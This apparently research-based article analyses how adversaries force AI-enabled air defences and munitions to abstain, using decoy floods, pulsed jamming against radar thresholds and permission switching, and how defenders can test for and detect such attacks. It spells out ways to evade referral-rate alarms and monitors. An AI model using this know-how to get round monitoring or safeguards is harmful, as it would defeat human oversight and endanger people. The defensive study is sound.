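| 0 | 30 | 41 |
| 1 | 90 | 46 |
| 6 | 390 | 120 |
| 7 | 450 | 1,400 |

The protection fails at seven false returns, because the tenth-ranked cell is then one of them. The detector then sets its threshold by multiplying the enemy's signal by its scaling factor, and it performs much worse than the simpler design. A defender can tolerate more false returns by choosing a lower rank, but Levanon estimates that using the fifth of 17 cells would lose about 3 decibels in normal operation, so the radar would need echoes about twice as strong.

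Other variants split the neighbouring cells into a group on each side of the cell under test. Levanon's slides describe one that uses the higher of the two averages, which reduces false alarms where the background changes abruptly, as at a coastline. It loses only 0.1 to 0.3 decibels of sensitivity in uniform noise, but a false return can hide a target more easily. A variant that uses the lower average ignores interference on one side, but it produces more false alarms where the background changes abruptly and is markedly less sensitive when there are few cells. An enemy can defeat it by placing a false return on each side.

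*CT-CFAR A Robust CFAR Detector Based on CLEAN and Truncated Statistics* (2025) describes one of several detectors that leave contaminated cells out of the estimate. A rule that discards the strongest cells still needs a cutoff, and an enemy who knows the cutoff can try to stay below it in many cells at once.

The published hardware demonstrations are on car radars. *RF Sensing Security and Malicious Exploitation* (2025), a survey, describes a system called MadRadar that estimates an unknown radar's settings from its signals in real time, then adds false objects, moves real ones or removes them. *Millimeter-Wave Automotive Radar Spoofing* (2022) used noise to remove physical objects from a car radar's detections. These results show that the attack works on real hardware, but not how well it would work against a weapon, because military radars have more ways to resist interference, such as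 changing frequency.

### Switching permission on and off

Pulsed interference can also make a weapon's permission to attack switch on and off repeatedly, which Oktenli calls "permission flapping" in the Modern War Institute article. Oktenli describes a munition that has correctly lost this permission, then briefly regains its link or gets one clean position fix. If the software restores a permission as readily as it removes it, the munition regains full authority at once, although most of the evidence is still bad.

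Suppose a munition needs 15 seconds of unbroken permission to complete an attack, and a one-second pulse of interference interrupts that permission every ten seconds. The munition has permission 90% of the time but never completes an attack. An enemy who controls when the interference stops can also cause a wrong attack, for example by stopping it only while a decoy is in view.

Oktenli's rule is to "contract immediately, but recover deliberately". A failed condition removes the permission at once. Depending on the mission, the permission returns only when the evidence has stayed valid for some time, an independent source has confirmed it, an operator has approved again, or some combination of these. This kind of gap between the conditions for switching off and switching on is called hysteresis. A thermostat that turns the heating on at 19 degrees and off at 21 uses it to avoid constant switching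 around 20.

Oktenli would also tie a restored permission to the evidence that justified it. If the target track, the position fix or the software model changes before the weapon fires, the permission has to be justified again. Otherwise a munition could regain permission while tracking a tank and use it on whatever vehicle the tracker picked up next.

The rule protects well against wrong attacks, but it makes forcing abstention easier. The table shows how much jamming is needed to permanently block permission if each pulse lasts one second and the evidence must then stay clean for a set delay.

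| Recovery delay | Jamming needed per minute |
|---|---|
| None | 60 seconds |
| 5 seconds | 10 seconds |
| 30 seconds | 2 seconds |
| 60 seconds | 1 second |

Oktenli argues against restoring permission after one good sample because intermittent interference can take fewer resources than continuous jamming and be harder to locate. The same fact counts against a long delay before restoring permission when the enemy only wants the weapon to stop, because short bursts could then keep it stopped. A jammer that transmits for two seconds a minute is much harder to find and destroy than one that transmits continuously.

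Independent evidence is a better basis for recovery than time alone. A munition might regain its permission after 5 seconds if its camera and radio receiver agree, and after 30 if it has only one of them. An enemy who wants to prevent this with short, rare pulses then has to disrupt both sensors. A fresh answer from an operator could end the wait at once if the link works and the operator is not overloaded with other referrals.

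*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) describes what it calls an authority-denial attack on software agents, in which an adversary produces evidence that looks bad in order to repeatedly cut the agent's authority and cancel its pending actions. Under its approach, a confirmed critical failure, such as a strong failure of a cryptographic check, should take effect immediately, while ambiguous observations of behaviour may need corroboration first. It also proposes, as a future extension, cancelling only the actions that the bad evidence affects.

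A munition near civilians that waited for corroboration would keep its authority to attack while in doubt, which Oktenli's rule is meant to prevent. The distinction is more useful for unarmed sensors. A camera that keeps reporting a track through one second of glare, and marks it as uncertain, endangers nobody directly.

### What each safeguard gives up

| Safeguard | Attack it resists best | What the defender gives up |
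|---|---|---|
| Hard limits on how far a threshold can move | Flood then strike | Relief for operators in a real flood, and the ability to follow large genuine changes |
| A baseline anchored to data that people have verified | Slow poisoning | Staff time, and accuracy as the data ages |
| Delayed recovery | Rapid switching | Time in which the weapon could have acted |
| A commander's approval for each change | Automatic loosening | Speed, and any change while the link is down |

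At the depot, a hard limit might stop the lower cut-off from rising above 0.1. The armed drone that scores 0.3 then stays in the queue however many decoys arrive, and the enemy has to disguise it much better to get it dismissed. The operator may still reach it too late, so the limit's value depends on the system's fallback. The limit also has to apply to the cut-off's total movement, because ConfGuard's limit on each step did not stop an attacker who took several.

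Radar thresholds must be able to rise much further. Suppose a safeguard stops Levanon's threshold, which noise crosses once in 100,000 tries, from rising above twice its normal power level. If the noise doubles in amplitude, its power rises fourfold, and the threshold can't rise enough to match it. The radar that checks 10,000 positions would then report about 32 false alarms in every sweep. That is far fewer than the 560 it would report with a fixed threshold, but at 45 seconds per alarm, an operator would still need 24 minutes to check one sweep.

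Anchoring works only if people check the data often enough. Arunkumar and colleagues tested a version of their monitor that updated its reference only when someone inspected the engine. With an inspection every 25 cycles, the attacker's success rate fell from 63.8% to 48.0%, and undisturbed engines generated no extra referrals. With an inspection every 50 cycles, the success rate was 65.5%, slightly worse than with no anchoring, because the old reference no longer matched the engine.

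A reference that stops moving can also cause false abstentions. The monitor leaves rejected estimates out of its history, so after a real change in an engine's condition, one rejection can lead to a run of others. With a history of five estimates and thresholds set window by window, this caused the monitor to refer 14.0% of undisturbed windows, against a target of 5%. Kloft and Laskov's switch has a related weakness. It freezes the baseline when innocent inputs start to look suspicious, so an enemy who can make them look suspicious may freeze it just before a change in the weather or in the friendly drones flying nearby.

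Requiring a commander's approval removes the automatic response that the enemy was exploiting, but a commander who sees only a long queue has no more information than the software had and might well approve the same loosening a minute later. Approval adds more protection if the commander has information that the software lacks, such as a neighbouring post's report that most of the incoming drones are foam.

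Commanders can also approve threshold changes in advance. They might allow the post to engage at a lower score while friendly aircraft are grounded, and set the hours before the raid begins. The post can then change its threshold without waiting for approval, and decoys cannot trigger the change. An enemy who learned the hours could plan around them. However, Ghafouri and colleagues assumed an attacker who knew the whole schedule, and the schedule still cut the defender's loss by 24%.

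## Testing for the weakness and spotting the attack in use

A defender who has chosen a threshold, a referral channel and a fallback still has to test how they work together under attack. The usual accuracy figures can be misleading here. Suppose 20 hostile drones approach the depot in a trial, and the post shoots down 4 and abstains on 16. Precision, the share of engaged objects that were hostile, is 100%. Recall, the share of hostile objects that the post caught, is 20% if the testers count abstentions as misses, but 100% if they leave them out.

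### What to measure

Counting abstentions isn't enough either. *READY or Not* (2026), a paper on deploying AI agents in companies, points out that a deferral rate doesn't measure what happens to the deferred cases, and it treats human review as part of the system under test. At the depot, that means running the trial with a real operator at the screen and recording at least four quantities.

| Measure | What testers record at the post |
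|---|---|
| Attacker's cost per forced abstention | Price of all the decoys, divided by the number of extra referrals they caused |
| Abstention rate under attack | Share of tracks that the post refers at several levels of enemy effort, compared with the ordinary 5% |
| Time to recover | Minutes from the end of the attack until the queue and the weapon's permissions return to normal |
| Real threats missed meanwhile | Armed drones that got no answer in time, and what the fallback then did about them |

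Suppose the enemy sends 45 decoys and 5 armed drones an hour, and the post refers them all. With the 20 ordinary cases, that makes 70 referrals an hour. By the queue formula, about 75% of them wait more than 55 seconds once the queue has settled, so on average 3.75 of the 5 armed drones get no timely answer. Without the decoys, the average would be about 0.7. At $2,000 a decoy, the enemy pays $2,000 per forced abstention and about $29,000 for each extra armed drone that gets no timely answer. The second figure is more useful to a commander, who can compare it with the price of a Shahed.

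These measures aren't enough on their own, since a post that shoots at everything never abstains. The same trial should include friendly drones and light aircraft and count how many the post engages. Testers should also count stalls that the software doesn't record as abstentions, as Steinberg and Gal did when they measured disruption as well as stops.

The number of trials also matters. If an attack forces an abstention 10% of the time, the chance of seeing none in 29 independent trials is less than 5%. A tester who sees none in 29 trials can therefore be fairly confident that the attack's true success rate is below 10%, but the result doesn't apply to the more effective attacks an enemy will look for.

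### Deciding when an abstention is excessive

Testers can easily recognise a collision or a missile that hits the wrong aircraft. A halt is harder to judge, because stopping is often the right decision. Before testers can call an abstention a failure, they need a rule for when the system should have carried on, which software engineers call a test oracle.

The clearest published method comes from research on self-driving cars. *Too Afraid to Drive* (Wan, Shen and colleagues, 2022) describes PlanFuzz, a tool that searches for harmless objects that make a car's planning software give up a manoeuvre. PlanFuzz checks the software against a set of planning invariants, each of which specifies what the car should do in a given driving situation when the surrounding objects meet certain conditions. For example, a car following a lane should keep driving if every stationary object lies outside the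 lane.

PlanFuzz then searches for a counterexample. It places objects at random and moves any that break the conditions, such as a box in the lane, which goes back to the roadside. It runs the planner and measures how close the code came to a decision to stop. It keeps the arrangements that came closest, alters them and tries again.

One flaw was in Apollo, the open-source driving software of the Chinese company Baidu. Apollo kept 0.4 metres clear of any stationary object. Two cardboard boxes just outside the lines of a 2.7-metre lane, one on each side, therefore left 1.9 metres for a car 2.11 metres wide, and the planner treated the empty lane as blocked. The buffer is sensible for one box on a wide road, but nobody had checked how it would work with boxes on both sides of a narrow lane.

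Wan and colleagues tested three planners, two versions of Apollo's and one from Autoware, another open-source system. PlanFuzz found nine flaws, seven of which could stop the car permanently. An ordinary fuzzer, a program that feeds software random inputs, found none in 24 hours, while PlanFuzz needed 46 seconds on average. A defender who tests a weapon only with random clutter could likewise miss flaws that let an enemy stop it easily.

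In most of these tests the planners received perfect information about the objects, so the flaws were in the decision rules, not the sensors. For one flaw, the researchers also drove a real car by hand past a box and a rubbish bin in a car park and fed the recorded sensor data to Autoware, which output a decision to stop in every frame. The tested software is several years old. PlanFuzz needs the planner's source code, which a weapon's buyer may not have, and it cannot prove that a planner has no flaws left.

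The flaws were harder to fix than to find. Only one of the nine flaws was probably a programming error. The other eight came from cautious settings or cautious logic, and Wan and colleagues warn that relaxing them might make the car less safe. They suggest, but did not test, a margin that shrinks as the car slows down.

Later tools have extended the method to smaller losses of performance. *Decictor* (Cheng, Xie and colleagues, 2024) changes a scene in ways that should leave the best route unchanged, such as adding traffic cones well clear of it, and then compares the route the car takes with the original. From six starting scenes on Apollo, it found an average of 63.9 cases in which the car took a worse route, compared with 35.4 for the best of nine other methods. It discards runs in which the car never arrives, since other tools already detect those. For a weapon, the equivalent of a worse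 route would be a decision that comes 20 seconds late.

Metamorphic testing compares two runs of a system against a rule for how its output should change, or not change, when its input changes in a known way. Testers don't have to know the right answer to either run. *Constrained Co-evolutionary Metamorphic Differential Testing for Autonomous Systems with an Interpretability Approach* (2025) uses such rules, including one that a car steering round an obstacle should not steer differently because more road users have appeared. *AutoMT* (2025) uses language models to extract rules from traffic law, and had three testing experts judge whether each rule matched the law.

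A tester at the depot could begin by checking that adding a harmless object to the sky does not change how the post handles a different object. The tester would replay the recorded approach of an armed drone twice, once alone and once with ten decoys in another sector. The post whose cut-off rose with the length of its queue would fail, because it refers a drone scoring 0.3 in the first run and dismisses it in the second. A cell-averaging radar would fail if a strong false return hid the nearby drone.

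The rule doesn't cover smoke or good decoys, because they change the evidence about the target itself, and abstaining may then be correct. For those cases, testers can give the same sensor data to several trained operators. If nearly all of them identify the drone correctly in the time available, the system's abstention was excessive. If they are as unsure as the classifier, testers should check whether the fallback limits the damage.

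### What the Pentagon's manual requires

The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), in effect since 9 December 2024, already covers part of this work for American testers. It governs operational and live-fire testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems and concentrates on supervised learning, the training from labelled examples that most classifiers use. It excludes reinforcement learning and generative AI until test procedures for them mature, so it would not cover a weapon built around a vision-language model.

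The manual calls for test methods that evaluate robustness against adversarial inputs. Testers must keep an independent set of data that the developers never see, including examples unlike the training data and possibly spurious or erroneous inputs. They must combine live trials with simulation to explore failure states and learn how well the system works in degraded states. Live-fire tests must include "counter-AI techniques, data poisoning, interrogation, evasion, and extraction". Interrogation matters because an enemy who can probe a post and watch its reactions can work out where its threshold lies.

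Testing continues after fielding. The manual requires a monitoring plan, timely detection of data drift, and support for automatic alerts and for switching to safer modes. Under the manual, testers also measure how quickly the system responds to inputs and how much work it can handle. At the depot, the tests would have to include the operator for those figures to show how many decoys the post can handle.

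The manual has no separate heading for forced abstention. It names accuracy, precision and recall as metrics for a model, and leaves each programme to add others suited to its mission. A programme could therefore comply while treating abstention under attack as safe behaviour. The adversarial trials and workload measurements could show that it is unsafe, but only if testers combine them by attacking the system while a real operator handles the referrals. The Department of Defense's companion *DT&E of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) covers tests during development and lists adversarial and continuous testing among its methods.

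Practice lags behind the instructions. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, runs a programme called SABER to build a team that attacks AI-enabled ground and air vehicles in realistic exercises. According to DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness*, nobody has practically demonstrated adversarial AI attacks in operational settings, so the security risks of such systems "remain largely unknown". DARPA plans a series of these exercises, in which the team will also demonstrate what works for the defenders.

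### Plotting permissions during an attack

Oktenli notes in an article for the Modern War Institute that the manual requires all the pieces needed to record a weapon's permissions over time, but doesn't make that record standard. He advises testers to plot the permissions during the attack and check when the weapon's authority shrinks, whether it returns too early and whether pulsed interference makes it switch back and forth. He also advises them to check whether an old authorisation still applies after the software version changes.

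A munition might be allowed to follow a radio signal without its camera, but not to attack a vehicle without it. In a test, smoke covers the target from minute 10 to minute 14, and the plan requires 30 seconds of clear evidence before permission to attack returns. The plot should show permission to attack ending at minute 10 and resuming at 14 minutes 30 seconds, while permission to track continues throughout. If permission to attack ends 20 seconds late, the munition could have fired into the smoke during that time. If permission to track also ends, the munition was restricted more than necessary.

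Oktenli's questions mostly concern weapons that have too much permission, but the same plot shows how easily an enemy can take permission away. Four minutes of smoke removed four and a half minutes of permission, so the ratio of permission time lost to attack time was about 1.1. A one-second pulse of interference every 30 seconds would keep this munition's permission from ever returning, which gives a ratio of 30. A programme could set a maximum for this ratio, as it does for wrong engagements.

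### An alarm on the referral rate

A test result describes the system and the enemy as they were on the day of the test. Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026), in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, argue that some evidence about AI agents can only be gathered once they are in service, and that decisions to field them should expire under defined conditions. Their study excludes narrow classifiers, but a drone classifier's test results also become outdated whenever the enemy changes its decoys. The defender therefore needs a way to detect an attack while the system is in use. The obvious signal is a rise in referrals, as in the alert that Waymo added after the blackout.

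A fixed hourly limit reacts slowly and ignores everything below it. The cumulative-sum alarm, which the statistician E. S. Page published in 1954, adds up small pieces of evidence instead. Suppose the depot wants to detect a rise in its referral rate from 5% to 15%. After each track, the software updates a running total:

new total = the larger of 0 and (old total + *z*)

If the post referred the track, *z* is ln(0.15/0.05), or +1.10, because a referral is three times as likely during the attack. If it did not, *z* is ln(0.85/0.95), or −0.11. Without an attack, the small deductions outweigh the additions, and the total keeps returning to zero. During an attack, the total climbs, and the alarm sounds when it reaches a chosen level.

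With the alarm level at ln 1000, or about 6.9, false alarms will be at least 1,000 tracks apart on average. During the attack each track adds an average of 0.15 × 1.10 − 0.85 × 0.11, or about 0.07, so the total takes roughly 100 tracks to reach 6.9. Fifty decoys an hour bring the post's traffic to 450 tracks an hour, of which it refers 70, or just under 16%. At 450 tracks an hour, 100 tracks take about 13 minutes, while a drone at 50 metres a second crosses the last 5 km in 100 seconds.

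A better formula would not make the alarm much faster. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) explains that each observation after a change supplies a certain average amount of evidence, and that rarer false alarms require more evidence before the alarm can sound. When false alarms have to be rare, this sets a minimum delay for any detector, and Page's rule comes close to it. *Sequential change-point detection* (2022) shows that the time between false alarms grows exponentially with the alarm level, while the delay grows only in proportion to it. At the depot, accepting ten times as many false alarms would shorten the delay by about 33 tracks, or four and a half minutes.

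The guarantee of 1,000 tracks is also conservative, since the true average for these numbers is around 30,000 tracks, or about three days of ordinary traffic. The post could lower the level to about 3.4, accept a false alarm every two and a half hours and detect the attack in about 50 tracks. Detection would still take nearly seven minutes, and a crew that hears three false alarms a shift may stop responding to the alarm.

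The alarm's usefulness depends heavily on how the enemy spaces the decoys. The table assumes an alarm level of 6.9 and a total that starts at zero.

| Attack | What the alarm does |
|---|---|
| Five altered drones spread over an hour | The referral rate is 6.2%, so the total keeps falling back to zero |
| Two decoys just ahead of one armed drone | The total reaches 3.3 and the alarm stays silent |
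| 50 decoys spread over an hour | It sounds after 12 or 13 minutes |
| Ten decoys at once | It sounds at the seventh referral in a row |

The total climbs steadily only if the referral rate exceeds about 9%. An enemy who knows the settings could send 18 decoys an hour and usually not set off the alarm. The alarm protects the post against the rest of a long flood of decoys, or against the next raid, but a drone already on its way arrives before the alarm sounds. The fallback therefore has to be safe to use before anyone knows that an attack has begun.

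Several posts can pool their evidence. If four posts suffer the same flood, the combined stream reaches the alarm level in about a quarter of the time one post would need. But if the enemy floods only one, the pooled stream contains 130 referrals in 1,650 tracks, or 7.9%, and the alarm probably won't sound. A sector commander should therefore run an alarm at each post as well as one for the whole group. *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* (2026) surveys research on this problem.

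The cumulative sum has performed well in a simulation on other software. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) simulated an attacker who steadily replaced 12% of the inputs to a safety filter. The cumulative sum caught the attack every time, after 88 inputs. A test that compared a sliding window of recent inputs with a reference sample caught it 55% of the time, after 1,421 inputs. Results on more realistic, mixed traffic conflicted with the simulation, so the paper recommends validating the alarm on representative traffic first.

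Traffic at the depot is mixed. The formula assumes that referrals arrive independently, but gulls come in flocks and rain blurs every echo at once, so real false alarms will be more frequent than it predicts. *SHIFT-JEV* (2026), a system for monitoring decisions by language models, instead sets each alarm level by simulation, so that at most 5% of undisturbed streams raise a false alarm. A post could do the same by replaying weeks of its own recorded traffic. *SHIFT-JEV* also runs three detectors side by side, one of which checks whether the mix of answers in the last 50 decisions has changed.

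### Attack, weather or new surroundings

An alarm shows that something has changed but not why. Arunkumar and colleagues argue that a referral rate far above the normal spread across a whole fleet of engines is evidence of attack. They call an alarm on that rate the obvious next step, but did not test one. A high rate on a single engine is weak evidence because undisturbed engines vary widely. In their data, the monitor referred an average of 2.3% of an undisturbed engine's readings, but at least 7.6% for one engine in ten.

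Natural change also raises the abstention rate. Arunkumar and colleagues set the monitor's tolerance on simulated engines that wore smoothly, then ran it on engines that switched between operating conditions. It referred 4.0% of readings on average and 6.1% in the worst run. Both figures are far below the 96.1% under the forced-abstention attack, but an enemy who forces only a few abstentions could produce a rise similar to the natural one.

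No single clue settles the question, but several together often will.

| Clue | Bad weather | New surroundings | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where referrals rise | All sensors of one type, at neighbouring posts too | Wherever the new object or background is | In sectors or at hours that suit the enemy |
| Other records | The forecast or a rain gauge agrees | The post has moved, or a friendly unit has new drones | Neither explains it |
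| How it changes | Fades with the weather | Stays for days | Shifts when the crew changes frequency or moves a sensor |
| What checked cases turn out to be | Familiar objects, blurred | A type missing from the training data | Decoys or false signals |

The crew can turn the third row into a test by changing the radar's frequency. Rain doesn't follow a radar to a new frequency, so interference that reappears there a minute later is probably deliberate. The second row is the easiest for an enemy to exploit, because the enemy can read the forecast and attack in fog. Finding fog therefore doesn't rule out an attack. Suppose the post normally refers 12% of tracks in fog, and the crew correctly sets the alarm to expect that rate. The same 50 decoys then raise the rate to about 22%, and the alarm takes about 24 minutes to detect them instead of 13. With 98 referrals an hour, the operator is overloaded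 long before that.

The last row is the most informative and takes the longest to fill in. *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts* (2025) describes a cumulative-sum chart that signals when outcomes stop matching a model's predictions, for example because new types of object have appeared. At the depot, the outcomes would come from operators' answers, camera footage and wreckage. If half the tracks that score 0.5 still prove hostile, the scores remain sound and the post is seeing more difficult traffic. If nearly all of them prove to be a friendly unit's new quadcopters, the model needs new training data. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) describes an alarm that goes off only when a change in the inputs increases the model's errors excessively. This alarm would not go off for a harmless new kind of bird, but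 it could also miss a forced abstention unless the defender counts referrals and delays as losses.

### What the crew should do

If the evidence points to an attack, the crew should leave the cut-offs unchanged and switch to the plan the commander approved beforehand. The plan might include grounding friendly drones, so that the post can fire with less risk, and bringing in a neighbouring post's operators. The crew should drop expired cases from the queue and warn other posts, which may be attacked next. They should also stop any adaptive baseline from learning from the current tracks, and save the recordings for the people who train the classifier.

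In bad weather, the post needs more staff, a second type of sensor, and settings that the commander has approved for fog or rain. Engineers should not retrain the model on blurred echoes from one night, because the weather will clear. They should change the model only when the surroundings are new. In that case, people should label a sample of the new objects, engineers should retrain or recalibrate the classifier, and testers should repeat the attack trials before the new version goes into service, because a change that reduces ordinary referrals may make the post easier to paralyse.

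Often the crew will not know whether a change is natural or the result of an attack. They can freeze the baseline until morning, accepting some extra false abstentions if the change turns out to be natural, and refuse to loosen the firing threshold, because a wrong shot cannot be undone.

The alarm should not disengage the system automatically. The manual supports automatic disengagement, which suits a weapon that has begun to attack the wrong things. But at the depot, seven decoys in a row are enough to set off the alarm, so if the alarm also switched off the post, the enemy could disable it for $14,000.
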